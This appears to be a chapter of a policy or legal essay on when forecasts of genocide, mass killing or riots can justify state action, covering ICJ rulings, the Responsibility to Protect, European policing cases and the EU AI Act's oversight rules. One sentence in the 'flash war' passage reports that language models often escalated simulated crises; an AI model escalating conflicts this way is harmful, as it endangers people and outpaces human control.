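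### The duty to prevent genocide

States that join the 1948 Genocide Convention promise to prevent and punish genocide, which means killing or certain other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, explained when the duty to prevent begins. Its ruling on that duty concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995.

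The ICJ (2007) held that a state has to act as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if it isn't certain that genocide will occur. It must use all the means reasonably available to it, although it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends on its influence over the likely perpetrators, which varies with distance, political ties and the limits of international law. A neighbour with close military ties to a militia therefore has to do more than a distant trading partner, even if both have read the same forecast.

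Serbia had exceptional influence over the Bosnian Serbs because of its political, military and financial links with them. The judges found no proof that Serbia's leaders knew of the plan to kill the men of Srebrenica, but thought those leaders could hardly have missed the serious risk once the Bosnian Serb army decided to take the enclave. Wesley Clark, an American general, testified that President Slobodan Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander not to do it. Milošević denied saying so. The Court found, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had done nothing to stop the massacre.

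Effectiveness counts for less here than in the decision rule. A state cannot escape blame by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. Effectiveness does matter for compensation, and Bosnia received no money because the judges could not conclude that Serbian action would have averted the massacre (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007).

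The 2007 judgment also holds that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. A government that ignored twenty warnings, each with a 5% risk of genocide, would breach the duty once on average. It would face no legal consequence for ignoring the other nineteen, although it behaved the same way each time.

A new judgment may have changed this. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026, the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The judges accepted that at least 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh (*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*). The Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Trapp 2026, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*). The judgment treats prevention as a separate obligation. The judges found, also by nine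 votes to six, that Myanmar had breached it by doing nothing to hold back civilians who joined the soldiers' attacks.

Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the judgment as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. On the broadest reading, ignoring such a risk would be unlawful even if no genocide followed. But genocide did take place in Myanmar, so the case does not show how the Court would treat a state that ignored a risk when no genocide followed. The case also concerned a government's conduct on its own territory, and offers little guidance on what a distant state must do about a forecast.

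The 2007 judgment gives no figure for a "serious risk", so it does not settle whether a model's probability could amount to one. Judge Skotnikov, who voted against the finding on prevention, called the duty "hardly measurable at all in legal terms". In asylum law, the US Supreme Court reasoned in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a person with a 10% chance of being shot or tortured at home can have a well-founded fear of persecution. If a 10% danger to one person is enough for asylum, a 7.5% danger to thousands is not obviously too small to be serious.

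The harder problem is that the Early Warning Project forecasts mass killing, which, unlike genocide, doesn't require an intent to destroy a group. If we assume that one mass killing in five is a genocide, India's 7.5% risk of mass killing would mean a 1.5% risk of genocide. The ICJ also inferred the risk at Srebrenica from specific facts, namely an army about to take a particular enclave and the hatred between the two communities. A country's place in a ranking is unlikely by itself to oblige a state to do much about the perpetrators.

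A forecast should oblige a state to look more closely, because the duty covers what a state should have learned, and a minister cannot easily plead ignorance of a published one. In *Atrocities do not begin with killing*, the barrister Helena Kennedy argues similarly that the law requires the British government "to look, not look away", and she calls for published criteria and clear triggers for updating its risk assessments.

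### The Responsibility to Protect

The threshold for military intervention is higher. In 2001 a commission that Canada had set up proposed the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass violence. The commission would have allowed military intervention against large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended" (feared), or large-scale ethnic cleansing. It accepted that states could use force before large-scale killing began if they had clear evidence that it was likely. It also required a last resort, proportionate means, the right intention and a reasonable prospect of success. It declined to say how many deaths count as large-scale.

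Governments adopted a narrower version at the UN World Summit in 2005. They declared themselves ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. "Manifestly failing" describes a failure that others can already see, so a forecast of future failure, however accurate, would not meet the test.

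A forecast could have met the 2001 wording, but almost no current forecast would. If "likely" means more probable than not, the 5% yearly risk for countries on the Early Warning Project's list is far too low. Some year-ahead forecasts of armed conflict exceed 50%, but their threshold for conflict is a few deaths a month.

The 2005 text is also a political declaration. Forlati observes that it is not always clear how far such commitments on prevention become binding law. The UN Charter still prohibits the use of force on another state's territory unless that state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or it is in self-defence. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, partly because it feared a massacre in Benghazi as government troops approached the city. The government had already been killing protesters for a month, so the Council was not acting on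 a forecast alone.

### Police action before disorder

Courts have examined police forecasts of disorder much more closely, because people the police stop or detain can sue. In March 2003 police in Gloucestershire stopped three coaches taking about 120 people from London to a protest against the Iraq war at the Fairford air base. Officers found helmets, masks and home-made shields on board. The commander expected trouble if the coaches reached the base, but did not think a breach of the peace was imminent where they had stopped. His officers sent nearly everyone back to London under escort.

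In *Laporte* (2006) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled this unlawful. Under English common law, police may act in advance against a breach of the peace only if it is imminent. The judges also thought the police had acted too early and too indiscriminately. Many passengers, including Jane Laporte, had given no sign that they would be violent, and officers at the base could have dealt with any who were. The ruling fits the idea that violence is imminent once the time left is about as long as the response takes. The police could still have responded at the base, so they would have lost little by waiting.

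The European Court of Human Rights set a test for detention in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018). Copenhagen police expected Danish and Swedish hooligans to fight around a football match in October 2009. They first talked to fans, then began detaining people after a large fight broke out. They held 138 spectators, including three men who later complained that police had kept them for more than seven hours. The Court found no violation of the men's right to liberty.

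Under its test, the authorities must show that the person would "in all likelihood" have taken part in a concrete and specific offence, and say where and when it would have happened and who the victims would have been. Detention is justified only if milder measures would not have been enough, and police must release the person as soon as the risk has passed, normally within hours.

A forecast about a place cannot meet that test. If a model gives a 90% chance of a riot in a square with 2,000 people, and 100 of them would join in, the chance that any given person there would riot is 4.5%. Police would need evidence about the person, such as an officer's report of seeing him hand out bottles to throw.

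English law is much more permissive about searches. Under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, an inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can authorise officers, for up to 24 hours, to search anyone there without suspicion. Because the inspector need only believe that violence may occur, a local forecast for the next day could help to justify the authorisation. If 5,000 people pass through the area and ten of them carry weapons, police who search at random will, on average, search 499 unarmed people for each armed one.

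| Test | Response | How probable | How soon | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention (2007 judgment) | All lawful means within reach | Serious risk | No time limit | A group in danger |
| Responsibility to Protect, 2001 | Military intervention | Likely, on clear evidence | No fixed period | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing |
| Responsibility to Protect, 2005 | Collective action through the Security Council | State already failing | Now | Four named crimes |
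| *Laporte* | Turning protesters back | Reasonable belief | Imminent | The people whom police stop |
| *S., V. and A.* | Detention for hours | In all likelihood | Normally within hours | Place, time, victims and the person's part |
| Section 60 | Searching anyone in an area | May happen | Within a day | An area |

Today's forecasts best fit the tests at the top and bottom of this table. The genocide test has no time limit, so a yearly probability can count as part of the evidence. *Laporte* requires a belief about the next few minutes or hours, which a monthly forecast cannot support. A next-day protest forecast doesn't help much either, because most protests stay peaceful.

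### Rules on automated decisions

These tests apply whether a person or a computer proposed the response. The European Union's AI Act also restricts the software itself. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. The ban would cover a system that picked out likely rioters by their friends, neighbourhood and musical tastes, but not software that helped an officer assess a man whom witnesses had seen stockpiling petrol bombs.

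The EU AI Act's ban on some crime predictions mostly doesn't cover forecasts about places and crowds. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that location-based crime prediction generally falls outside the ban unless police go on to profile individuals. The Act's list of high-risk police uses also mostly covers tools that assess individuals. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act. A foreign ministry could therefore assign mediators automatically from a conflict forecast without taking on any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

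Those duties include human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and it lets lawmakers exempt the police from that rule. It does not require a second opinion on whether someone is dangerous. The oversight duties were due to apply to police systems from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states both backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

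An EU directive on police data, in force since 2018, bars police from taking a decision that seriously affects a person solely by automated processing, unless a law allows it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that an official's signature may not satisfy such rules. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That case concerned general data protection law, which has similar wording, so judges could apply the same reasoning to an officer who approves detention flags without reading the files. In a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, and required a person to check every match.

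Residents of a district that a model rates as dangerous have no such protection, because the forecast names none of them. If patrols come eight times in ten years for riots that never happen, no single automated decision exists for a resident to challenge. They can challenge only what the officers do, under tests like those in *Laporte* and *S., V. and A.*

### New talks on human control

In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. These rules would not necessarily stop a government from letting a forecast decide when to send ordinary soldiers.

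*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, proposes a broader "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI. For conflict warnings, the difficulty is deciding what counts as control, since a minister who approves a trigger in January may know nothing about the crisis that sets it off in June.

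### Arguments for delegation

The simplest argument for letting a machine decide is speed. This argument is conclusive for air-raid sirens but much weaker for forecasts made months ahead. Suppose a country has a 10% risk of an outbreak of violence that would do $100bn of damage, and a $1bn response is 25% effective today but 24% effective after a week's review. The delay loses $100m of expected benefit. If the review catches one false alarm in five and rejects no correct warnings, it saves an average of $180m in unnecessary spending, so it is worth the delay. A two-month review that caught the same share of false alarms but cut effectiveness to 20% would not be worthwhile, because the delay would lose $500m of expected benefit.

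Consistency is a better argument for a fixed rule in slow crises. The rule gives the same answer for an ally and a rival with the same risk score, while ministers may be stricter with rivals. But equal scores do not always mean equal danger. A country with few reporters may score too low, and the rule will then miss it every time. An auditor can find a consistent error like this by comparing scores with later evidence, but finding a similar error in hundreds of separate ministerial decisions is much harder.

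A rule can also commit a government in advance. If ministers agree in a calm year to fund mediation whenever the forecast risk reaches 10%, the money goes out even if they never meet to discuss it. When Britain chose its least ambitious option for protecting Sudanese civilians, officials did not have to explain publicly why they had rejected the others. With an automatic trigger, funding would have started unless someone stopped it and gave a reason.

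One objection to committing in advance to act on forecasts is that the governments that most need such a rule are the least likely to adopt it. A cabinet that wants to protect a trade partner can leave that partner's wars out, or repeal the rule. But repealing a published rule is a visible act that opponents and courts can use as evidence. Governments can get much of this benefit without automating the response by requiring a minister to decide within, say, ten days whenever a forecast passes a set value, and to record the reasons.

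### Arguments against delegation

The most common objection to delegating the decision is that a parliament can question a minister who sends troops to the wrong town, but not a program. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be fairly to blame for what a learning machine does if its makers and operators could not have foreseen it. A government can avoid most of this problem by using a model that does not change while in use, publishing the threshold and naming the minister who approved it. International law also holds a state responsible for its officials' conduct, whatever tools they used. But the minister has to know, for example, that at a threshold of 20%, up to four in five of the resulting curfews would be needless.

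A single rule can also repeat one mistake in many places at once. Suppose twenty officials independently decide whether to order a curfew in their own town, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly ordering one. On average, one town gets a needless curfew, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 100 million. If all twenty towns rely on one model with a 5% chance of a data feed fault that wrongly triggers curfews, the average is the same, but each fault puts all twenty under a needless curfew.

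Operators can limit this danger by capping the number of responses a system may start in a week. But a real wave of unrest can look like a malfunction and also reach the cap. Britain's 2024 riots, for example, spread to many towns within days. A system that reaches its cap should therefore pass the remaining cases to people instead of dropping them.

The objection to coercing people who have done nothing holds even if the model is accurate. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid (*The Probable and the Provable*, 1977). Any given spectator has a 50.1% chance of having got in without paying, which is nominally enough to win a civil case. Yet few people would let the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random. The 50.1% comes from totals for the whole crowd and includes no information about what that spectator did.

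Supporters of prediction can answer that police officers also rely on generalisations, often worse ones. If a tested score wrongly flags fewer people than officers do, refusing to use it would leave more innocent people in cells. This is a good reason to let a score guide where officers look. It doesn't justify detaining someone on the score alone, because he can't dispute a statistic about people like him the way he could dispute a claim about his own conduct.

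Finally, automated systems may escalate a crisis too quickly for anyone to stop it. On 6 May 2010, as trading programs reacted to one another, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In *Army of None* (2018), the security analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war" between military systems, whose effects nobody could undo. Language models often escalated the simulated crises described earlier, which makes this worry harder to dismiss.

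People escalate too, and software can enforce restraint. For example, a system could be set not to raise an alert until a commander has called the other side. But both sides would need similar rules, and each would have a reason to switch them off if it feared that the other already had. A mistaken grant to mediators doesn't create this problem, because no one is waiting to strike back.

### The alarm, the cheap response and the use of force

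The objections are weakest when the machine only determines when to warn someone with the power to act, and that person decides what to do. Automatic alarms would prevent officials from holding back a warning until they are sure, as the Foreign Office reportedly asked researchers to do over El Fasher. A ministry that had received a detailed warning of genocide also could not easily claim that it had not learned of the risk. Some ministries might prefer not to receive such warnings, but they could still be responsible for what they should have learned.

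Mueller and Rauh's effective-intervention cutoff produces about 25 warnings a month, which is more than a minister can consider properly. A desk officer could receive every forecast above 4%, and the minister only those for countries that pass a higher cutoff or whose risk has risen sharply. Public alarms need more care than internal ones because they can change the risk.

A machine can also start an inexpensive response if the possible loss is limited and people are free to refuse the help, as with most automatic triggers already in use. Suppose a $100,000 mediation grant has a 5% chance of preventing clashes that would do $50m of damage. The grant is worth making if the risk of clashes is above 4%. At a 10% risk, ten grants cost $1m and avoid $2.5m of damage on average, even though about nine go to places where no clashes were coming. Having senior officials debate each grant would add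 little. Harm to other people also counts as a loss, so a machine should not start an internet shutdown.

Curfews and detentions do not meet this condition because people cannot refuse them. A person should make these decisions, using evidence about the time, the place and, for detention, the individual.

Delegation is hardest to justify for the use of force. An automatic trigger that sent troops into another country without its consent would break the UN Charter unless the Security Council had authorised the operation or the sending state was defending itself. A government can consent in advance, as Macedonia in effect did when it asked for peacekeepers in 1992. Even with consent, automating the order would save little of the time a new UN mission takes to reach full strength. Keeping trained troops and transport ready would speed up the response far more.
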